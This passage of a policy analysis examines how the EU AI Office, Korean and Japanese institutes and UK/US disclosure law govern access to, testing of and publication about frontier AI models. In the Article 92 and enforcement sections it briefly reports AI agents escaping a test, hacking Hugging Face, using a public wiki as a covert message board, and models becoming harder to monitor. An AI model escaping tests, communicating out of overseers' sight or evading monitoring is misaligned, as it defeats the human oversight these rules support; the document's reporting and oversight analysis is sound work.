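The process starts when a developer notifies the Commission, as Article 52 requires, that a model qualifies as having "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model qualifying, or of knowing that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

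Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not oblige the AI Office to test each new model, so a model can reach the market without any government having examined it.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. According to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can make the request after a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It can also do so after a reasoned request from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement.

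Under Article 92, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows no changes to this article by the Digital Omnibus.

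*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission demand access to model weights, source code, the servers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

After a problem comes to light, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

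Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, while Cornelißen applies the 3% limit to those violations as well. The text of Article 101 supports Cornelißen, because it lists refusing information or access with the other violations under a single limit.

### When a developer refuses access to a model on the market

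Take an American developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, whose model is already on sale in the EU. The Scientific Panel warns the AI Office that the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The case could then go as follows:

1. The AI Office asks for the developer's cyber test records. The developer sends a two-page summary. If the summary is incomplete or misleading, the Commission could already fine the company.
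2. The Commission adopts a decision demanding access to a version without cyber filters within 15 days. The decision specifies the technical means of access and warns of the fines. The developer refuses.
3. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can take the model off the EU market as an interim measure, before it opens a formal case.
4. The Commission opens a case and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
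5. The Commission fines the developer up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission could also use Article 93 to have the model restricted or withdrawn. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern, so refusing access might help the developer avoid such an order by preventing a proper evaluation. The article does not attach that condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission might therefore find this more severe step easier to justify, though it would still have to show that the step was proportionate.

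Like a British statute, these measures could penalize a developer for refusing to hand over a model, but they could not themselves give testers access to it. The threat of a penalty is probably enough to persuade most large developers, but a company that expects the test to go badly might prefer to accept the penalty.

### What the office can do before release

It is unclear whether the Commission can legally evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts companies' internal testing beyond the Commission's reach.

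Some parts of the Act, however, suggest that it also covers unreleased models. The duty to notify can apply while a model is still in training. Under the Act's preamble, developers should evaluate systemic-risk models before first putting them on the market. The interim measures also include preventing a model from "being made available on the market", which could cover one that has not yet been released.

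The dispute matters in practice because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face over the summer had escaped from a test. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission could argue instead that a developer with other models on the market must manage the risks of its testing. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

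Suppose the developer in the example plans to launch a new model in March. In January, the AI Office can ask about the developer's internal tests and safeguards in a structured dialogue. It can also send formal questions about the models already on sale, and the answers may reveal how the developer is handling the next one. If the Office demands access to the unreleased model, the developer can invoke the research exemption, but only until the model goes on sale in the EU. The Act requires no approval before launch and sets no waiting period, so customers would already be using the model while the Commission prepared its demand.

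A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos 5.1. The Commission would then struggle to claim that the model was on the EU market.

### What developers report under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds much of the detail on reporting that the Act leaves out. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

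Developers of systemic-risk models who sign the Code send the AI Office two main documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which describes how the company handles systemic risks across its models. The company must complete a new framework at least two weeks before releasing the model that requires it, and give the office access within five working days of completing it. The framework must also explain who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) devotes most of its legal analysis to these roles because it found they needed the most clarification.

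The second document is a report on the particular model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If AISI tested the model, the AI Office might therefore receive its findings only if AISI's agreement with the developer permits it.

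The developer has to provide the model report by the time the model goes on the market. The full version may come up to 15 working days later if the developer supplies an interim report and the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith. The AI Office learns far more from the report than the public does, but even a report submitted on time could arrive on launch day, leaving the office little or no time to act on it before release.

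Developers can redact the report they send to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. If the US government classified some of an American company's test results, the office might receive a report without the findings it most needed.

Signatories disclose less to the public. They publish summaries of the framework and model report, with high-level descriptions of the test results and safeguards, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Signatories make these judgements first, although the AI Office can question them.

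The Code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

### The duty of confidentiality in Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The duty protects trade secrets and source code, investigations, and public and national security, among other things. Officials may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Unlike a confidentiality clause in a voluntary agreement, the duty also protects developers who hand over a model unwillingly.

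Outside experts appointed by the Commission must meet the same standard. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss them if they no longer protect secrets adequately.

The duty has exceptions:

- Officials can still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings.
- They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it.
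- The protection of trade secrets gives way in cases covered by EU trade secrets law, which include the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest.
- Companies still have to provide information under national criminal law.

AISI and CAISI, the EU's natural partners, test models but do not regulate them. It is therefore doubtful whether the Commission could use the exception for foreign regulators to send them a developer's secrets.

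In a case that may lead to a fine, the Commission can also release information that a company calls confidential. It must first decide that the information is not really secret, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure, and give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still publish the information, but it must first issue a decision that gives its reasons and then wait at least another week, during which the company could go to court.

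Article 78 does not make every finding secret. The Commission could probably announce that a model had failed a cyber test without revealing how the test worked or what the developer had disclosed. But Article 92 does not require it to publish the results of an evaluation, or even to announce that one has taken place, so the public may learn very little from the Commission's tests.

### How the European Parliament can question the office

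EU treaties oblige the Commission to answer questions from members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answers those about the AI Office. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen gave staff numbers and reminded him that access to models would become mandatory in August.

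MEPs can also invite officials to committee meetings. Agence Europe reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, explained the coming powers to them and said the Commission could restrict a model "in extreme cases". Companies are freer to decline invitations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that Anthropic declined a meeting with MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

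The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but MEPs are very unlikely to do so over one unanswered question about a model. They are more likely to use the EU budget, which they help to set, to press for more staff or better reporting. Article 78 limits what the Commission can tell them in public, but an agreement between the two institutions lets MEPs see some confidential documents under security rules.

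### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Some of the most advanced developers received requests, but others had been in close contact with the Commission for months and so did not. Virkkunen did not name any of them.

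Reports differ on how many companies were asked about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, writes that more than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links that number only to questions about copyright. Euractiv had interviewed Virkkunen, so its narrower account is probably safer to rely on, and the number of companies asked about safety remains unknown.

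On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident to it, but a spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. A late report could break the Act's rule on delay, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied without knowing the date of the report.

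On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation that raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

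By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to a report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The main dispute over access concerned Anthropic's Mythos models. Before August, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same. IAPP quotes Regnier as saying the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by then.

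The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) makes clear that the agency's access resulted from negotiation, not an Article 92 order. The Commission's new powers may have strengthened its bargaining position, but the timing alone cannot prove it. AISI, which has no such powers, had tested Mythos Preview in April.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 order or a fine. Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. Christoph points out that none of the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, led to a fine within a year, but that they still made companies take the law more seriously.

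### Are there enough experts to use the powers?

Critics argue that the AI Office has too few staff. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced" and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A right to inspect model weights is of little use without people who can analyse them, and good tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy, can take months to build.

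Staffing figures partly support the critics. The Commission set a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025 (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25*). Virkkunen's later reply to Müller put the total at just over 140, with more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Shortly before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) then reported an "additional 38 people" to monitor companies. It is unclear whether these were all new recruits or partly the same team.

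The office also had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although it had recruited specialists from Oxford, Google and AISI. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

In response to the objection, the Commission says that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that they can call on ENISA. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel and hire outside experts. This only partly answers the objection, because the office has shown that it can send information requests and assess the replies, which requires lawyers and policy staff as well as engineers, but has not yet shown publicly that it can run a demanding test of a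 frontier model.

Outside experts may also be hard to find. The Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects independence, but it may count against private evaluators with recent experience with frontier models, because they usually gain that experience by working with developers. The Commission has held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence, and has sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations.

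In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders to fund more capacity to verify what companies report, such as their computing use and test results. They argued in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The Act requires the Commission to report to the Parliament and national governments by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

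## South Korea and Japan: testing institutes under new AI laws

South Korea and Japan each set up a testing institute in 2024 and then passed an AI law. The Korean law names the institute but gives the power to investigate developers to a minister. The Japanese law does not mention the institute and contains no penalties. Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model.

### The Korean institute and Article 12

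The Korean government opened its AI Safety Institute in Pangyo, south of Seoul, in November 2024. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research organisation, rather than a ministry. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* describes the safety institute as a centre for joint research and information exchange between companies, universities and research institutes.

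The first director, Kim Myung-joo, named the risks as loss of control over AI, misuse by people, and technical failures such as bias. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*, Kim planned to run safety tests on deepfakes because the government had already set aside money to counter them. On the same day, 24 Korean companies and institutions formed a consortium around the institute.

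The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, on 26 December 2024, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the institute already existed when the Act was signed. South Korea thus put an existing body on a statutory footing, roughly as the British government had promised to do with AISI.

The institute's legal footing is fairly weak. Article 12 says only that the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate such an institute, so a minister might not need a new Act to close it. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts it more strongly, summarising the article as establishing the institute under the ministry. The article also lets the government contribute to the institute's costs within its budget, but sets no minimum.

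The institute's tasks under Article 12 include analysing risks, developing standards and techniques for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. These tasks give it a reason to test models but no right to obtain them. The Act's structure supports this reading. In the translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 12 is in a chapter on policy bodies, alongside the presidential AI council and a policy centre, and investigations are not covered until Article 40.

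### What the Korean minister can demand

Developers of the largest systems have to report to the minister. Article 32 requires them to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and to submit the results. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that a system must meet three conditions before this duty applies:

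- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, found that no Korean model had reached it and only a few American ones probably had. More models have probably reached it since, but the duty still falls mainly on foreign companies.

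The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company above certain thresholds, such as an average of one million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year, must appoint a representative in South Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* lists submitting the safety results among the representative's tasks. The ministry therefore has someone in the country to question, even if the developer operates from abroad.

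Article 32 leaves the timing and method of reporting to a ministerial notice, and it does not require a developer to hand over the model. According to Park, the ministry asked the institute to draft the guideline on these safety duties. The institute therefore influences what developers must do, but developers send their reports to the minister.

Article 40 contains the compulsory powers. If the ministry suspects that a company has broken certain duties, including those in Article 32, it can demand data, inspect the company's premises and examine its records. If it confirms a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes these powers as covering business records, operational documents and "other critical materials". It is unclear whether they extend to a working copy of a model, or to a version without safeguards. Because the ministry must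 first suspect a violation, it could not use Article 40 to test every new model before release.

The Act also lets the minister entrust some work to specialist bodies. The examples ITIF gives from the Act's draft decree include industry surveys, help with data centres and running expert committees, but not investigations. The institute could presumably advise the ministry during an inspection, but the minister would still make the demand.

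Suppose an American developer has a model with two million users in South Korea, and the model is above the computing threshold and meets the other two conditions. The developer sends the ministry a report that barely mentions hacking, so the institute asks for a version without cyber filters to check that risk. The developer can refuse, because the Act gives the institute no right to the model. If the ministry suspects that the developer never assessed the risk properly, it can demand the internal test records and then order the developer to do a proper assessment. If the developer ignored the order, it would face a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

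A fine of that size would matter little to a frontier developer, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Korean order might still matter, but much more because a company with Korean customers and government contracts may not want an official finding to harm its reputation and business than because of the fine.

Park reports that the ministry announced a one-year grace period for investigations and fines when the Act came into force. Until it ends in January 2027, the ministry will investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses.

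The Act punishes leaking secrets more severely than defying the ministry. ITIF writes that anyone who reveals company secrets learned while carrying out duties under the Act can be jailed for as long as three years or fined as much as 30 million won. That fine is also the maximum penalty for a developer that defies the ministry. If the secrecy rule applies to the institute's staff, a tester who leaked a developer's results could go to prison.

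ITIF would drop the computing-power threshold and amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to test models after release, in fields such as healthcare and finance, and to publish its findings. It argues that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since developers can make a model much more capable after training with little extra computing, and better chips and algorithms soon make any threshold outdated. This criticism is stronger than ITIF's case for replacing early checks with later ones. A model may well behave differently in a hospital than in a laboratory, but an institute that tested only released models could not warn anyone about a dangerous hacking ability before attackers could use it.

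### What the Korean institute has tested and published

The institute kept the results of its model evaluations private for more than a year and a half. In June 2026 it decided to start publishing them gradually, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). By then it had tested major Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones. The institute said that publishing results in more detail would make its evaluations more transparent.

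Like AISI, the institute can test open-source models without permission, but it needs the developer's help to access a closed model before release or to switch off the model's safeguards. It does not appear to have published a pre-deployment evaluation of any frontier model, or an agreement giving it regular access to unreleased ones.

The South Korean government has also sought closer relations with developers. In June 2026, South Korea became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The partnership could make it easier for the institute to obtain models, but OpenAI would still have to agree to provide them.

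Kim has a larger ambition for the institute. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) reports that South Korea hopes to evaluate AI systems as a third party if the United States and China find it hard to inspect each other's. Both might accept inspection by a third country more readily than inspection by a rival.

The plan would need the consent of both sides, because neither superpower's developers have to give the institute anything beyond what Korean law requires. China might also doubt the institute's neutrality. Park notes that the South Korean government paid careful attention to American technology companies' views on the AI Basic Act because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and the need for access to American technology.

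The institute also needs more experience. After a visit, 정 (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* that the institute was still building a national system for evaluating AI safety in October 2026. An outside evaluator would need a public record of demanding tests to settle a dispute between two superpowers, and the institute has only begun to create one.

### The Japanese institute and the AI Promotion Act

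Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency overseen by the economy ministry. The agency has its own statute, but the government created the institute by an administrative decision. Several ministries take part in the institute's work, so it coordinates policy across the government as well as studying evaluation.

The AI Promotion Act followed in June 2025. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), does not name the institute. It creates the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all the other ministers belong to. The Act mainly aims to increase the development and use of AI, and its rules for companies are brief.

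Four articles affect what the government can find out or ask for:

- Article 7 says that businesses that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
- Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI.
- Article 16 has the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and give companies guidance and advice.
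- Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents and explanations from public bodies, and ask anyone else to cooperate if it finds this "particularly necessary".

None of these articles gives officials a right to enter a company's premises or obtain its models, and the Act sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate. Article 16 is also a poor basis for testing before release, because it directs the government to analyse cases in which harm has already occurred.

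Japan's government may be able to put some public pressure on companies by naming those that violate their obligations. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* says Article 16 allows this. Article 16 does not mention naming, but it lets the government provide information and take "other necessary measures", so the reading is plausible.

If criminals used an American company's model to hack a Japanese hospital, the government could study the case, advise the developer to tighten its filters and ask for its internal test records. Article 7 of the Act obliges the developer to cooperate. If the developer sent nothing, the government might name it publicly, but the Act would not allow the government to fine the company or take the model off the market. Japanese companies often follow non-binding official guidance, but a foreign developer with few Japanese customers would have less reason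 to.

Article 25 does affect the institute indirectly. The headquarters can request documents from public bodies, including the Information-technology Promotion Agency, so ministers could use the Act to ask for the institute's findings. The Act does not specify what should happen if the institute has promised a developer to keep those findings confidential.

The Japan AI Safety Institute does not appear to have published a pre-deployment evaluation of a named model. To help companies test their own products, it has published guides on what to evaluate and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) begins with national strategies, plans and institutions. The institute carried out its best-documented tests with other countries' institutes.

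Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute on evaluation methods in October 2025. This arrangement is also voluntary, and agreeing to work on methods does not necessarily include giving the institute access to the company's next model.

In December 2025 the cabinet approved Japan's first AI Basic Plan under the Act. The business consultancy TIMEWELL writes that the plan would expand the institute towards 200 staff, which it compares to the size of the British institute. With that many staff, the institute could run far more tests of its own, but it would still need developers' consent to test closed models before release.

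### Five other bodies and the international network

Other governments have also set up testing bodies without passing a dedicated Act for them. The Australian and Canadian institutes are part of their countries' industry departments, so they resemble AISI in form before its move to the Cabinet Office. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. India's institute is part of a government AI programme and divides its work among universities and other partners. France's institute connects several existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national research institute for computing, and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat coordinates them. None of these arrangements gives the testers the power to demand a model.

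South Korea and Japan belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as do Australia, Canada, France and Singapore, but India does not. The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test, which covered academic knowledge, accuracy in answering from a supplied text, and performance in several languages.

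The second joint test examined how well the safeguards of two open-weight models worked in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean. Testers translated thousands of prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and compared human judgements of the answers with an AI model's judgements. The results varied between languages, so a developer that tests its safeguards only in English may miss failures that Korean or Japanese users would see.

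A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. The network's published reports on these exercises concentrate on how to test and how far testers in different countries can get comparable results. The first two exercises needed no developer's permission, because the models were already public. Using public models makes joint work much easier to arrange and publish than the British and American tests of o1, but it doesn't let any government examine a model before its release.

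## How far test findings can be made public

The international network can easily publish its joint tests of models that anyone can download. When a government tests an unreleased model, much more of the information is sensitive. It falls into five layers:

1. the fact that a test took place;
2. its scope and the testers' access, such as which version they had and for how long;
3. its method, from the general design down to the exact questions;
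4. its findings;
5. what the developer changed as a result, or refused to change.

A testing body can publish some information about its tests and withhold the rest. AISI, for example, described its tests of o1 in detail but withheld its biology results.

### What secrecy protects

The best reason to hide the existence of a test is commercial. If officials confirmed that they were testing a company's next model, rivals would learn that a launch was close. But this reason no longer applies once the model is released, and the question Narayan declined to answer in January 2026 was about models already released. Security might justify silence about a particular exercise with an intelligence agency, but it is hard to see how it could justify silence about every test.

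Developers may also want to hide how much access they gave testers. A company that allowed three weeks with an unfiltered model might be pressed to do so again, while one that allowed four days might look uncooperative. Governments have a security reason to hide where they keep a model's weights or how testers connect to them. These reasons don't justify hiding how long the test lasted, which version of the model testers used or whether its safeguards were on. Readers need those facts to interpret the result, because a model that failed at a task in four days of testing might have succeeded in three weeks.

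Publishing a test's method in full can ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data. A detailed description of a test environment might also help future models recognise it. Testers therefore have good reason to keep questions secret while they are still using them, but this reason does not apply to the number of tasks, their difficulty or the scoring rule. Readers need the scoring rule to interpret a score, as o1's two different scores on the same American hacking tasks showed.

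The main worry about publishing findings is that they could help an attacker. Software security researchers commonly handle this by telling the manufacturer about a flaw privately, allowing time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishing. Testing bodies could do something similar, but repairing one model does not protect others with the same weakness, so the exact wording of a successful attack may stay dangerous for longer. A success rate is seldom dangerous on its own, except when a test uses classified knowledge to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because an attacker could learn from the score how far to trust the model.

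The strongest reason to keep a developer's response to test findings secret is that publishing it could discourage future cooperation. A developer that expects public criticism for rejecting advice can withhold its next model from testers. This is a weak reason to hide repairs, which usually make the developer look responsible. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic publicised its work with government testers in 2025 and disclosed a weakness so severe that the company rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it.

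It is harder to decide whether to publish a developer's refusal to make a proposed fix. The developer has more to lose from publicity, but the public also has more need to know, because the flaw may still be in the product. The developer should have a chance to reply, since it may have had a good reason to refuse, for instance if the proposed filter would also have blocked ordinary chemistry students. It is unclear how much cooperation a testing body would lose by publishing refusals. OpenAI continued to share new models after AISI's incident report of August 2026, while Anthropic withheld one.

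### British law on confidential information

In Britain, the duty of confidence limits what AISI may reveal, while the Freedom of Information Act 2000 can force it to reveal more.

The duty of confidence comes from judges' decisions. It generally applies, even without a written contract, when information is not already public and the recipient knows, or should know, that it is confidential. A developer that explained its filter design to AISI in a meeting could ask a court to stop AISI from publishing the design. AISI could argue that publication was in the public interest. That defence might succeed if the developer was hiding a dangerous flaw from its customers, but probably not if AISI only wanted to satisfy curiosity about how the filter worked.

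Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds and should normally get an answer within 20 working days. The Act covers AISI because AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. If AISI became a separate body, the Act might no longer cover it. Parliament left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency outside the Act when it created that agency in 2022.

Three exemptions are the most relevant to AISI's tests:

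- Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- Section 41 covers information obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets, and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests or would be likely to.

Sections 24 and 43 are subject to a public interest test, so officials must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 has no such test, but officials still have to consider the public interest because disclosure in the public interest is a defence to a claim for breach of confidence. Under section 41, however, the information stays confidential unless the case for disclosure is strong enough to justify breaking a confidence.

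Much therefore depends on whether AISI obtained the information from the developer. Training records and filter designs clearly count as obtained from the developer, but a success rate that AISI measured does not, unless it would reveal something the developer supplied. To withhold its own findings, AISI would probably have to rely mainly on section 24 or 43 and weigh the public interest.

The same reasoning applies to AISI's access agreements. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's deal with Ryanair, the Information Tribunal ruled that a public authority does not "obtain" an agreed contract from the other side. AISI would therefore struggle to use section 41 to withhold a whole agreement with OpenAI, although it might be able to remove technical details OpenAI had supplied.

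No exemption specifically covers the fear of losing cooperation. Ministers could argue that losing access to models would harm national security, or rely on section 36, which covers harm to the conduct of public affairs. The public interest test applies to both arguments. Section 23 gives information from the intelligence agencies much stronger protection, with no such test. Because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, its comments on an AISI test would almost certainly remain secret.

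Neither the Information Commissioner, who handles complaints under the Act, nor a tribunal appears to have ruled on AISI's access agreements. In a related request to another department, someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport for all its agreements with 14 named companies and organisations, including two Anthropic companies (*FOI2025/08916*, 2025). The department refused because the search would cost more than the £600 limit, which represents three and a half days' work for one person. It suggested asking about two or three companies instead.

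The department never got as far as considering confidentiality, and AISI was not part of it. A request to the Cabinet Office for AISI's agreement with one developer would be much harder to refuse on cost. Officials would then have to explain which parts of the agreement were confidential and why.

Freedom of information requests have produced some administrative facts about the government's AI work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that it had run no trials under its separate memorandum with OpenAI, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The department also released some information about an AISI conference within a week of a request, as its *FOI2024-00412* (2024) shows. Neither request shows whether the public can see the results of a model evaluation.

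### American law on company information

The American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) also has an exemption for business information. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person", as reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Statutory Appendix*. A "person" here can be a company.

The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for the food-stamp sales of individual shops. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, a lower court had ordered the release because the evidence that it would harm the shops' ability to compete was speculative. The Supreme Court reversed and gave the word "confidential" its ordinary meaning.

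Officials now ask up to three questions, set out in the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*. They first ask whether the company normally keeps the information private. If it does, they ask whether the government promised, explicitly or implicitly, to keep it confidential. If so, the information is confidential. If there was no promise, they ask whether the government indicated, when the company supplied the information, that it would become public. The information is still confidential if the government gave no such indication.

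What CAISI tells developers before a test can affect what is disclosed later. If it promises secrecy, Exemption 4 will probably protect any private information they supply. If it says it will publish a summary, developers cannot reasonably expect its contents to stay secret.

Pollack and Singh (2023) point out in *Foreseeable Harm* that the Supreme Court did not require the government to show harm. Before the ruling, the government had to show harm only when companies were obliged to submit the information. The ruling therefore changes little for CAISI's voluntary tests, but it would make it easier to keep records secret if a law compelled developers to hand them over.

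Exemption 4 also has no public interest test like the one in Britain's section 43. Since 2016 American agencies have had to consider whether disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest that the exemption protects. But Pollack and Singh discuss a reading in which the protected interest is confidentiality itself, so any release would cause harm and the requirement would add almost nothing.

As in Britain, it matters who produced the information. Courts have generally held that a government agency's own findings do not come "from a person", although the agency can withhold parts that would reveal what a company supplied. A research agreement with a company can allow findings from joint work to be withheld too. *15 USC 3710a*, reproduced by OpenJurist, protects what the company supplies and lets the director of a federal laboratory protect the results of the joint work for up to five years,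 including from FOIA requests, if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them.

Protecting the results is optional, so a director could publish them unless the agreement prevented it. NIST called the 2024 testing agreements memoranda of understanding, and Axios reported that a spokesperson used the same term for the updated versions. That term does not determine whether this law covers the agreements.

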